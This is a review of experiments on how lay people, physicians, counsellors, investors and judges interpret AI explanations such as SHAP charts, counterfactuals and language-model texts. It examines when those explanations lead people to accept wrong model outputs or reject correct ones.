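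An earlier study by Kaur and colleagues, *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), supports this. As Chromik and colleagues summarise it, even data scientists and machine learning engineers took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. In Xuan and colleagues' disease-risk survey of the general public, more educated participants recognised slightly more of the unanswerable statements, but a background in science or technology made no clear difference.

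These studies do not show that professionals misread charts as often as lay people do, because the groups answered different questions. Even if data scientists read charts no better than lay people, they can check a doubtful conclusion by running the model.

### Do readers notice missing interactions?

Most of this evidence concerns other errors, because three of the studies did not ask readers whether the effect of one feature depends on another. The unanswerable statements in the disease-risk survey were about the direction of an effect or the importance of a feature. Schuff and colleagues studied how people perceive coloured words. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the rule depended on a single stretch of the line.

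The disease-risk survey came closest to testing whether lay readers can follow a joint effect, through some of its answerable statements. In the decision tree version, one map showed a patient whose prediction would change from low to high risk if glucose rose to 135 and BMI to 36, but not if only glucose rose. Participants judged either a true statement about the joint change or a false one about glucose alone. Across both models, 85% judged the map's statements correctly, compared with 53% for the counterfactual sentence, which also named two changes that the patient needed together. The comparison is rough because the statements differed in wording as well as display, but it suggests that lay readers can follow a joint effect when a chart shows both features at once. Needing two changes does not prove that the features interact in the score, since a threshold on an additive total can have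 the same effect.

In the credit interviews, all nine participants assumed that they could read the effect of each change from its own curve and add the effects together. Xuan and colleagues counted this as a supported reading, but it is correct only if the features do not interact, which nobody can assume of a neural network. Under the joint rule, for example, an older defendant who has never missed a court date scores 10. The curves for youth and missed dates would each show a rise of 5 points, so adding them gives a score of 20 for a young defendant with a missed date, but the actual score is 60. The study did not test whether participants would have noticed such an error.

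The most direct observations come from the six people who thought aloud in the study by Chromik and colleagues. All six realised that features interacted, but they often over- or underestimated how much. One noticed a cell with an unusually strong colour and inferred that the feature's effect must depend on something else. Another said that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, but missed that the pattern also involved a further feature, such as gender.

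These six people had unusually good conditions for noticing interactions. They could test invented cases and compare 16 loans side by side, so they could see the same value raise the risk a lot in one row and only a little in another. The instructions also mentioned interactions, since the top rating on the scale meant understanding "possible interactions" between feature values. A person who receives one chart about one decision has no second row to compare, and a single-feature summary does not name the other feature in the interaction.

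## Do explanations make people follow a model when it is wrong?

A reader who misunderstands an explanation can still make a good decision by following a correct output. The danger is greater when the output is wrong and the explanation makes it look sound. Over-reliance means following a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a model's wrong diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, calls reliance appropriate only when people can tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

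### Why agreement with the model is a poor measure

Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 defendants will miss court, and 80 of its predictions are right. Two decision-makers each agree with it 80 times. The first accepts only the 80 correct predictions, so every decision is right. The second accepts all 20 wrong predictions and 60 of the correct ones, so only 60 decisions are right. The rate of agreement therefore doesn't measure over-reliance, which means accepting the model's predictions when they are wrong.

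Overall accuracy can mislead too. If there are only two possible answers, then

$$\text{agreement}=pa+(1-p)b\qquad\qquad \text{accuracy}=pa+(1-p)(1-b)$$

Here $p$ is the share of the model's outputs that are right, $a$ is the share of right outputs people accept, and $b$ is the share of wrong outputs they accept (the rate of over-reliance). Suppose an explanation makes people more willing to accept everything, so that $a$ and $b$ both rise by $d$. Agreement then rises by $d$ and accuracy by $(2p-1)d$. If the model is right 80% of the time, a 10-point increase in acceptance raises accuracy by 6 points, even though nobody has become better at spotting errors. If the model is right 40% of the time, the same increase lowers accuracy by 2 points. Experiments therefore need to report results separately for right and wrong outputs.

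### Skin diagnoses by lay people and doctors

In the skin disease study mentioned earlier, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published it on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

The lay participants looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The model was right about ten of the 12. One group saw only its prediction and confidence. The others also saw a heat map of the areas that contributed to the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a text by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with answering without help.

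| Shown to lay people | All images | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The text looks best overall because the model was right about five images out of six. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding the text increased the gain by 4.8 points when the model was right and the loss by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, the text would do worse than the prediction alone once the model was right less than about 58% of the time.

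A wrong prediction with only a confidence figure already lowered performance by 14.6 points, so most of the harm did not come from the explanations. The extra loss with the text was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035), and the extra losses with heat maps and similar images were small. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told MIT IMES that a wrong model hurt performance more than a right one helped it. This is probably partly because lay people were right about 70% of the time without help, so they had more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix.

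Xu and colleagues found that the texts rarely described absent signs and more often applied vague criteria to features that were only partly present. In one case, the model misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the text pointed out that one half of the mole did not match the other. A lay reader could see some asymmetry in the photograph and take it as confirmation of the diagnosis.

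The physicians had a harder task because they had to type in up to three possible diagnoses for each image, from hundreds of skin diseases. The model was right about 79% of the time. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases, and the model's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the model was wrong, their accuracy barely changed with any of the explanations. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the model's errors.

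These accuracy figures do not support so strong a conclusion. With an accuracy of 11.5%, the physicians had few correct answers to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis would be over-relying on it, but her accuracy would not change. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and followed the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who gave correct answers only when the model was right, and found more of them among the students. This measure has a similar weakness, because it includes people who did not know the answers that the model got wrong.

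The text also helped physicians less than the bare prediction did (a gain of 17.7 points versus 25.8), but this difference could easily be chance. Physicians were also susceptible to the text. In the text group, the share of deferential physicians was 19 points higher when they saw the model's suggestion before making their own diagnosis than when they saw it after.

### Arguments for and against an answer

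Xu and colleagues' texts gave reasons for the model's prediction even when it was wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether it helps to include reasons against the model's answer as well. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

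| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Only the arguments for and against noticeably improved results on both counts. Participants accepted wrong answers most often when they saw the one-sided argument, yet they also rated it helpful most often for understanding how the model reached its answer. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the explanation that was worst for catching errors.

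In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the model's full reasoning accepted more of the right answers than people who saw no explanation, but they accepted wrong answers just as often. These figures do not support the study's further conclusion that full reasoning makes people accept answers whether they are right or wrong.

The study is also too small to settle the main question. Each figure for wrong answers is based on about 100 decisions, so the 7-point advantage of seeing both sides is only about one standard error. Opposing arguments also may not help everyone. On the few problems that participants said they could solve immediately, they did best with no explanation (80% correct) and worst with both arguments (62%).

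A score already includes the features that a SHAP chart shows lowering it, so those features are not reasons to doubt it. If a steady job took 5 points off a defendant's risk score, for example, the total already reflects that reduction. Doubting the score would require some other reason, such as an error in the record or a fact that the model did not have.

### Predictions from a table of features

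Risk scores and credit decisions usually start from a table of facts about a person. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) studied a similar setting with 300 online participants in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Half of them predicted whether defendants in the COMPAS data had reoffended within two years, and the other half predicted whether people in a census earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw either no model output, a prediction alone, or a prediction with an anchor. An anchor is a short rule listing a few feature values that are enough to fix the model's prediction, whatever the other features are.

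In the census task, predictions made people more accurate, but adding anchors made no statistically clear difference. In the reoffending task, neither predictions nor anchors clearly improved on the 63.7% accuracy people reached unaided. The model was right in about 69% of those cases, so its predictions could add little. People could tell to some extent when a model was wrong, but anchors did not significantly improve this ability. A good anchor is a better short explanation than a top attribution, yet anchors did not clearly help. This suggests that an accurate explanation of what produced an output doesn't tell readers whether the output is right.

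Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested prose explanations instead of rules in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, predicted either a person's income or whether a student would pass a course, and wrote explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants followed predictions with explanations more often than those without, whether the predictions were right or wrong. The explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy, and the persuasive styles made no meaningful difference to it.

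These results are compatible with explanations making people more likely to accept predictions, whether right or wrong, by the same amount. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases, so a 5-point rise in acceptance would raise accuracy by only 2 points, which could easily go undetected with 40 people per group. The explanations may therefore have had an effect even though no change in accuracy was found.

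Explanations do not always measurably increase over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without a natural-language explanation and 37.7% with one. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a small decrease in over-reliance to a moderate increase.

### Models with two and eight features

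If short explanations encourage over-reliance because they make a model look simple, people should be more likely to follow a model with fewer features. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either eight features or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others did not. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation of the model differed.

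People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at working out what it would predict. They did not follow it more closely than other people followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights. The third experiment confirmed this with a measure called weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is a person's estimate before seeing the prediction $m$, and $u_2$ is the estimate afterwards. Someone who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after seeing a prediction of $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure separates people who changed their minds from people who agreed with the model to begin with. Like agreement, it does not measure whether the advice was right.

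The researchers measured over-reliance with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model was additive, so it added the full value of each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms and priced the apartment far too high. To correct the price, participants had to notice an interaction between bedrooms and bathrooms that the model lacked. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's weights corrected the price less than people who did not. The number of features had no strong effect.

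Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and visible weights no longer made a significant difference. The harmful effect was also absent from the third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they saw the model.

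On this account, a shorter explanation could reduce over-reliance by leaving the reader more attention for the case. People also relied too little on the model for ordinary apartments. Those who adjusted its predictions would on average have been more accurate if they had accepted them.

### Placebo explanations

An explanation might also persuade people simply by being there. To test this, researchers use placebo explanations, which look real but contain no information about the case.

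In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave 796 online participants bar charts for pairs of models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings. Participants chose which model in each pair would be more accurate on new listings. Some saw SHAP attributions, some saw the weights of a linear model (ridge or lasso), and some saw random numbers. The charts showed between one and 19 features. The table gives the share of correct choices, where guessing would score 50%.

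| Chart | Smaller set of features | Larger set of features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP attributions | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

The placebo group, who saw charts of random numbers, did better than guessing with the larger set of features, and overall they did as well as people who saw the real weights of the linear models. A likely reason, according to Dinu and colleagues, is that each chart came with the model's error on one example listing. Choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right five times out of ten with the smaller set and six out of ten with the larger. Without the placebo group, a score of 60% would have looked like evidence that the charts worked.

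SHAP did better than the placebo, by 3 points with the smaller set and 9 with the larger. Part of the 9-point gap may come from the models themselves, because a bigger difference in quality is probably easier to spot. With the larger set, the two models behind the SHAP charts had test scores of 0.65 and 0.29, while the ridge models scored 0.61 and 0.46. The number of features in the chart had no detectable effect on people's choices.

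*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used placebos to study prose versions of SHAP output. A model predicted a French household's weekly electricity use from nine features, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the SHAP values into short texts. The same two language models, rather than human participants, then estimated the size of each prediction's error. They always received the features, the SHAP values and the prediction model's general accuracy. In some conditions they also received the text for that week, or a placebo text written for a different week.

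| Text shown to the LLM judge | Correct estimates | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither text significantly improved accuracy. Both raised confidence slightly, with no significant difference between the two increases, so confidence seems to have depended more on the presence of a text than on its content. The placebo's increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

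The effect on detecting errors was larger. Lukassen and colleagues falsified the past consumption figures to make the model's predictions unreliable, for example by entering very low use in cold weeks. The LLM judges recognised 30% of these predictions as unreliable without a text, and 15% with a text that described the falsified figures as if they were normal. For unaltered weeks, the texts slightly increased the share of predictions that the judges correctly called reliable, from 95.0% to 98.3%. The texts therefore made the judges more likely to call a prediction reliable in both cases, much as explanations made Marusich and colleagues' participants more likely to follow any prediction.

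In these experiments, language models made the judgements, not people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the effect would be larger in people, but their experiments cannot show this. There is also some evidence that prose helps human readers. Marusich and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Martens and others, people understood a model's reasoning much better from a story based on SHAP values than from the raw SHAP output. The stories did not change how often people agreed with the model.

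### Explanations that are easy to check

The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit of being right. In the simplest version of this idea, checking is worthwhile if

$$(1-p)\,V>C$$

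where $1-p$ is the chance that the output is wrong, $V$ is the value of correcting it and $C$ is the cost of checking. If one output in ten is wrong and each correction is worth £20, it makes sense to spend up to £2 worth of effort on a check. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it lowers $C$ enough.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations saved people no effort. For example, checking a calorie estimate for each ingredient of a meal takes about as much work as estimating the calories in the whole meal.

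In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes, but in harder mazes, people who saw explanations over-relied less than people who saw only the AI's answer. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand, and over-reliance also fell when correct answers earned more money. In the last study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations for harder mazes and on explanations that were easier to follow.

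These findings suggest that explanations don't always encourage people to follow a model blindly. But mazes are unusual in that an explanation can make the answer easy to check, because someone who traces the proposed route can see whether it reaches the exit.

A single-feature summary is quick to read, but it seldom makes the output easier to check. A decision-maker who reads "the main reason was a missed court date" can look up the date in the file within minutes and catch any error in the record. If the record is accurate, the decision-maker still does not know whether the score exaggerates this defendant's risk, and may wrongly feel that the score has been checked too.

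### How far the results apply to a single feature

Of these experiments, only Dinu and colleagues' deliberately included single-feature charts. Their participants were choosing between models, not deciding whether to accept an output, so the results don't directly measure over-reliance. Alufaisan and colleagues did not compare short anchors with longer ones, though some of their anchors may have named only one feature. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared models with different numbers of features, not explanations of different lengths for the same model.

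The experiments with tables of features most closely resemble risk scores and credit decisions. They suggest that an explanation is unlikely to help people much to recognise wrong outputs, and that a prose explanation may make them somewhat more willing to accept any output. The experiments with skin images and exam problems are less similar. They show that a fluent argument can mislead people who lack the knowledge to assess it, but a sentence naming one feature contains much less argument than a paragraph of medical or mathematical reasoning.

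A short explanation could make people either less or more likely to follow a model when it is wrong. One plausible reason may persuade readers less than a full paragraph would, and it leaves them more attention for the rest of the file. But it also gives them fewer details that might contradict what they know. The dermatology study offers some support for this second effect, since lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic, according to MIT IMES. The field experiment with employment counsellors is closer to practice, because professionals saw a few selected features while making real decisions.

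## How does a highlighted feature change the decision-maker's own reasoning?

An explanation can change how a decision-maker thinks about the case as well as the model. A counsellor who reads that a college degree raised a jobseeker's predicted risk may wonder how a degree affects someone's prospects and give less thought to the rest of the file.

### Attention and causal over-attribution

Decision-makers already have beliefs about which facts matter. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* proposes that when an explanation names a feature, it makes any disagreement about that feature obvious and draws attention away from other features. The reader then gives the named feature more causal weight than it has in the model, which the paper calls causal over-attribution. The idea draws on psychological research showing that whatever stands out can affect what people regard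 as a cause. A counsellor usually has the whole file, and often has the jobseeker present, so the display hides nothing from them, whereas the readers in Guo and Spiess's theory cannot see the features that the algorithm leaves out.

Suppose an additive model gives a jobseeker 60 points, 6 of them for a college degree, and labels scores of 40 and above "high risk". A counsellor who thinks a degree should subtract 6 points instead could correct the score to 48, which is still high risk. Rejecting the label because of the degree would treat this 12-point correction as if it were more than 20 points.

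Readers can also mistake a feature's role in the model for a cause in the world. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* gives the example of jobseekers over 56, whose age group may raise the model's score. That does not show that being over 56 keeps people out of work. Some participants in the *EUCA* (2021) user study assumed that attributions were causal, and researchers make similar mistakes. According to Sarpong and Commey, published applied papers have used attributions to claim that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon, a claim that no standard method supports without strong extra assumptions.

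People's written reasons give some evidence of what they notice. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants judged predictions about whether borrowers would complete their loans or pay late. Those without explanations rarely mentioned gender at first, whereas those with explanations often wrote that they were trying to ignore it. One participant accepted a favourable prediction for a man because, according to the AI, men were more likely to complete their loans. Explanations helped some people correct a biased prediction, but overall the explanations made decisions less equal between men and women.

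Written reasons are only an indirect measure of attention. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) acknowledges that its researchers had assumed participants would examine every explanation equally carefully. It asks whether people look more closely when the AI contradicts their first instinct. If they do, a feature that conflicts with a reader's beliefs would get even more attention.

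### The employment-service experiment

Researchers proposed this mechanism and tested it in the European employment-service experiment mentioned earlier, which ran from October 2019 to June 2020. Counsellors had to assess each newly registered jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, meaning being involuntarily out of work for a year or more. A boosted tree model with 95 features gave them a probability and a risk label of low, medium or high.

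The researchers randomly chose three of six job centres to receive explanations. The 79 counsellors in those centres saw six SHAP features with each prediction, while the 77 in the other centres saw only the score and label. Counsellors then kept or replaced the label and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They received no feedback on their accuracy. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed.

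The researchers inferred what counsellors believed about each feature from their decisions at the centres without explanations, rather than asking them. They used lasso regression, a method that keeps the strongest predictors and drops the rest. One regression predicted the model's labels from the jobseekers' features, and another predicted whether counsellors would lower, keep or raise those labels. The model tended to treat a college degree as a sign of higher risk, but counsellors tended to lower the labels of people who had one.

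The main analysis covers 5,728 "high" predictions and adjusts for the model's risk score and the quarter of the year. Final assessments were less accurate in the centres with SHAP than in the others, by 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the six main features and by 13.9 points when it was. The researchers attribute the difference between these gaps, a 10.4-point fall in decision quality, to displaying the conflicting feature.

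Most of the fall came from cases where counsellors overrode the model. The table, calculated from the published regression coefficients, shows how much less accurate these overrides were than the labels counsellors kept.

| | Score only | Score and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| College education among the six main features | 15.6 points | 27.5 points |
| College education not among them | 43.3 points | 38.6 points |

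When counsellors saw no SHAP explanation, their overrides did much less damage if a degree was among the main factors in the model's prediction. They may have been weighing the degree together with other things they knew about the person. More than half of this advantage disappeared when the SHAP display listed the degree, which fits the idea that the display drew attention away from other facts. But SHAP could also have changed which cases counsellors overrode, so the results with and without SHAP may cover different kinds of jobseeker. The published regressions do not show whether overrides became more frequent.

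Showing the degree also raised counsellors' confidence by 0.17 points on the five-point scale when they kept the label, and lowered their confidence by 0.16 when they replaced it, compared with explanations that left the degree out. Counsellors who overrode the model in these cases made worse decisions, but they were also less sure of them.

### Doubts about the result

Three centres can be chosen from six in only 20 ways, so even if SHAP had no effect, the centres that received it would show the largest fall of any possible group of three one time in 20. The randomisation alone therefore cannot support a p-value below 0.05, yet the paper reports one below 0.001 for the 10.4-point fall. The regression treats the 5,728 predictions as independent, and the paper describes no adjustment for counsellors in the same centre sharing colleagues and a local job market.

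This result could come from a local difference in how graduates fared, but not from a centre having generally weak counsellors, because the analysis compares two kinds of case within the same centres.

The pandemic makes such differences more plausible. Everyone who registered during the experiment lived through the pandemic for at least part of the following year. Final assessments of "high" cases were about 8 points more accurate in the first half of 2020 than in late 2019, probably because more people stayed unemployed. The adjustment for each quarter accounts for changes that affected all six centres equally, but not for any that harmed graduates more in some towns than in others. If the pandemic was unusually bad for graduates, it would also have made counsellors' optimism about degrees look more mistaken than it normally is.

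Inferring counsellors' beliefs from their changes to the model's labels is also uncertain. Counsellors cannot raise a label that is already "high", so they can only lower it. A counsellor who lowers a graduate's label may believe that degrees protect people from unemployment, or only that the model exaggerates the risk. The researchers' earlier paper, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, lists a social integration subsidy among the features that led counsellors to lower the model's label. In the model, the subsidy was a strong sign of high risk, so by the later paper's reasoning it should count as a conflicting feature. Yet it was the strongest predictor of a "high" final rating from counsellors, so they can hardly have thought that it reduced the risk.

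### Two earlier reports on the same experiment

The first report on the experiment found much less harm. *Machine Learning Informed Decision-Making with Interpreted Model's Outputs* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2021) concluded that explanations slightly increased confidence and had a negligible effect on decision quality. This is compatible with the later result, because an average can hide harm in one group of cases. But the later effect appeared in one subgroup, for one feature, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

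In the 2022 paper, the researchers measured only confidence. They identified the seven features that best predicted counsellors' final ratings, then counted how many were among the six SHAP features. The effect of seeing SHAP on confidence was 0.28 points higher when at least four appeared than when none did. The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs. But most of the difference came from a loss of confidence. Seeing SHAP lowered confidence by 0.25 points when there were no shared features, while with four or more, confidence was only 0.03 points higher than in the centres without SHAP.

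The two papers also classify the same display differently. The 2022 paper counted a feature as shared whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, so a degree that raised the risk could count as agreement with counsellors who thought it should lower it. The later paper counted this as conflict. The 2022 paper found that confidence rose by about 0.1 points among counsellors who lowered a label when at least two shared features appeared. The later paper found that confidence fell when counsellors changed a "high" label and the display included the degree. This discrepancy may exist because the analyses covered different sets of predictions, but it leaves the role of prior beliefs unclear.

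### Investors who kept the model's reasons

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) measured people's reasoning before, during and after they saw explanations. In the first experiment, 607 online participants decided whether to invest money with a series of borrowers. They doubled their stake if the borrower repaid and lost it otherwise. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as competitiveness, patience and agreeableness.

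In an experiment by Bauer and colleagues, participants first judged ten borrowers without help, then 20 others with an AI's prediction of whether each would repay, and finally the original ten again without help. During the middle stage, one group also saw LIME bars showing how each trait had contributed to the prediction. The researchers used participants' patterns of investments to estimate how much weight they gave each trait.

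While the bars were visible, participants put 240% more weight on competitiveness and 95% more on patience, the two traits that LIME showed as most important. They put 45% less weight on agreeableness, which they had relied on most at the start but which LIME showed hardly affected the predictions. People who saw the bars also gave 27% less weight to the AI's prediction itself.

Some of these changes lasted into the final stage, where the bars' effect was still +149% for competitiveness and +59% for patience, but participants went back to relying on agreeableness. The explanations had strengthened beliefs that they already held without permanently weakening one that the model contradicted. Predictions without explanations caused no significant lasting change in the weights.

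| Correct decisions | Prediction only | Prediction and LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| With help | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| After help ended | 62.7% | 56.5% |

The loss of accuracy came mainly from the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, people who saw the bars refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only the prediction. The accuracy figures imply that nearly all these predictions were right. The predictions already included the negative effect of competitiveness, so investors who refused because of the negative bar were in effect counting it twice.

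This game probably exaggerates how much such mistakes hurt performance. About four in five borrowers repaid, so someone who always invested would have been right more often than the AI, whose accuracy was 69%. Almost anything that made participants less willing to invest would have lowered their scores. They also received no feedback, though feedback might have corrected their view of competitive borrowers.

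### Property professionals

In their second experiment, Bauer and colleagues asked 153 property professionals, who had almost 14 years of experience on average, to estimate the price per square metre of flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. Before and after the main task, participants stated how many euros they thought each of three features added or subtracted: the city, a balcony, and the district's share of Green voters.

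People who saw SHAP values changed these beliefs by an average of €299, compared with €165 for people who saw only predictions and €166 for people who had no help. Beliefs moved towards the SHAP values about 50% more strongly when the values had the same sign as the person's original belief. This difference was clear only for beliefs that people held with high confidence.

The professionals who moved towards the model's figures may have learned something true, but they also applied what they learned to a market the model did not cover. At the end, everyone estimated the price of one flat in Chemnitz, a medium-sized city in eastern Germany. For a district with few Green voters, people who had seen SHAP values estimated an average of €3,140 per square metre, while those who had seen only predictions estimated €5,141. The gap is more than three times the €613 that SHAP subtracted for such districts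 in Frankfurt and Cologne. Its size is uncertain because each person made only one of these estimates, so the averages come from small groups. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

### Rejecting a sound output

The harm in these experiments is that people reject correct outputs, the opposite of over-reliance. A reader may dispute the named feature and throw out a score that rests on many others, as the counsellors may have done with college degrees. A reader may also agree with the feature and count it again, as the investors did with competitiveness. Because the first error comes from disagreement and the second from agreement, choosing features that match readers' beliefs would not prevent both. A general warning to trust the model less would not prevent them either, since it could make readers reject even more correct outputs.

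Explanations do not always make people reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, natural-language explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type of data. Only the second increase was statistically significant.

None of these experiments tested a single-feature display, as the counsellors saw six features, the investors ten and the property professionals three. Showing only one feature could make it easier to reject a sound score, because a reader who disputes that reason sees no other support for the score. It could also reduce double counting if the feature shown is one that pushed towards the result, since the investors' mistake began with a bar that pointed the other way.

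## How do court judges and lawyers read explanations of risk scores?

Weighing reasons is part of a judge's job, and a lawyer is often present to point out what a risk score has missed. Judges might therefore read explanations better than the counsellors, investors and lay people in earlier studies. The main evidence comes from Yacoby and colleagues' interviews with only eight judges in two US states. Much more research has examined how judges respond to scores without explanations.

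### Eight judges and their cases

All eight judges worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, so only the explanations were new to them. They had been on the bench for 3 to 26.5 years, with an average of 16.4. Yacoby and colleagues met each judge by video call for about an hour and asked them to think aloud while deciding invented cases modelled on real ones from a county in Iowa. All the defendants were men charged with non-violent crimes. Each judge got through 4.4 cases on average.

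For each defendant, the judge first saw the charge, the risk factors, the scores and one of six recommendations, from A (release without conditions) to F (no release). After the judge made a decision, two red boxes showed the counterfactuals. One listed single changes to the record that would have made the recommendation less restrictive, and the other listed single changes that would have made it more restrictive. The researchers then asked whether the judge wanted to revise the decision.

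Yacoby and colleagues hoped these lists would show judges how sensitive a recommendation was. The simplified Dane County matrix from earlier illustrates what a judge could learn. Suppose a 22-year-old has a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date in the past two years. The table gives points, with the converted score in brackets.

| Change to the record | Missing court | New arrest | Recommendation |
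|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 (4) | 7 (5) | Cash bail |
| Aged 23 | 4 (4) | 5 (4) | Signature bond |
| No pending charge | 3 (4) | 4 (3) | Signature bond |
| No conviction | 3 (4) | 6 (4) | Signature bond |
| No missed court date | 2 (3) | 6 (4) | Signature bond |

Any one of the four changes would remove the recommendation of cash bail, so four different single-feature explanations are correct. Together they show that the defendant's score is only just above the cutoff. A judge who thinks the missed date had a good excuse, or that a 22-year-old is no riskier than a 23-year-old, has grounds to choose a signature bond instead.

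### Hypothetical changes read as facts

At first, all eight judges mistook the hypothetical changes in the lists for new facts about the defendant. One judge was considering a man who had missed two court dates, saw a line that described him with one, and asked whether that was now his record. The two boxes made the confusion worse because their changes pointed in opposite directions and could not all be true. One judge asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" Another asked whether two of the listed changes had happened together.

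Judges had particular trouble with hypothetical pending charges. They wanted to know what the charge was, because they would treat a serious one differently from a minor one. The Public Safety Assessment gives the same points for any pending charge, so the hypothetical did not specify one.

When the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges stopped using the lists. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" Another kept the same decision and felt more sure of it, although the list contained no new evidence about the defendant. Yacoby and colleagues conclude in the published version of the study that the counterfactuals did not alter the judges' decisions.

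The initial mistake would be more dangerous in a real court than the later indifference. Yacoby and colleagues point out that a judge who detained someone because of a conviction that existed only in an explanation would probably violate that person's right to due process.

After four judges had made this mistake, the researchers gave the next four more training. A live presentation explained what counterfactuals were, and the judges could ask questions and had to explain the idea in their own words. The presentation also suggested that judges could use counterfactuals to adjust the recommendation when a defendant's age was close to a cut-off, according to how much age ought to matter. Nearly all of these judges explained counterfactuals well, but they behaved like the first four when they worked on the cases.

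### The explanation from legal training

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that the difficulty came from the judges' legal training rather than a lack of statistical training. Law students learn to ask "but for" questions in negligence cases, such as whether the victim would still have been injured if the defendant had taken more care. These questions are about what would have happened if someone in the case had acted differently. A counterfactual explanation instead uses a hypothetical criminal record to show how the tool works, even though the defendant can no longer change the real one. On this account, the judges looked for a real change in the defendant, found none, and concluded that the information was irrelevant to their job.

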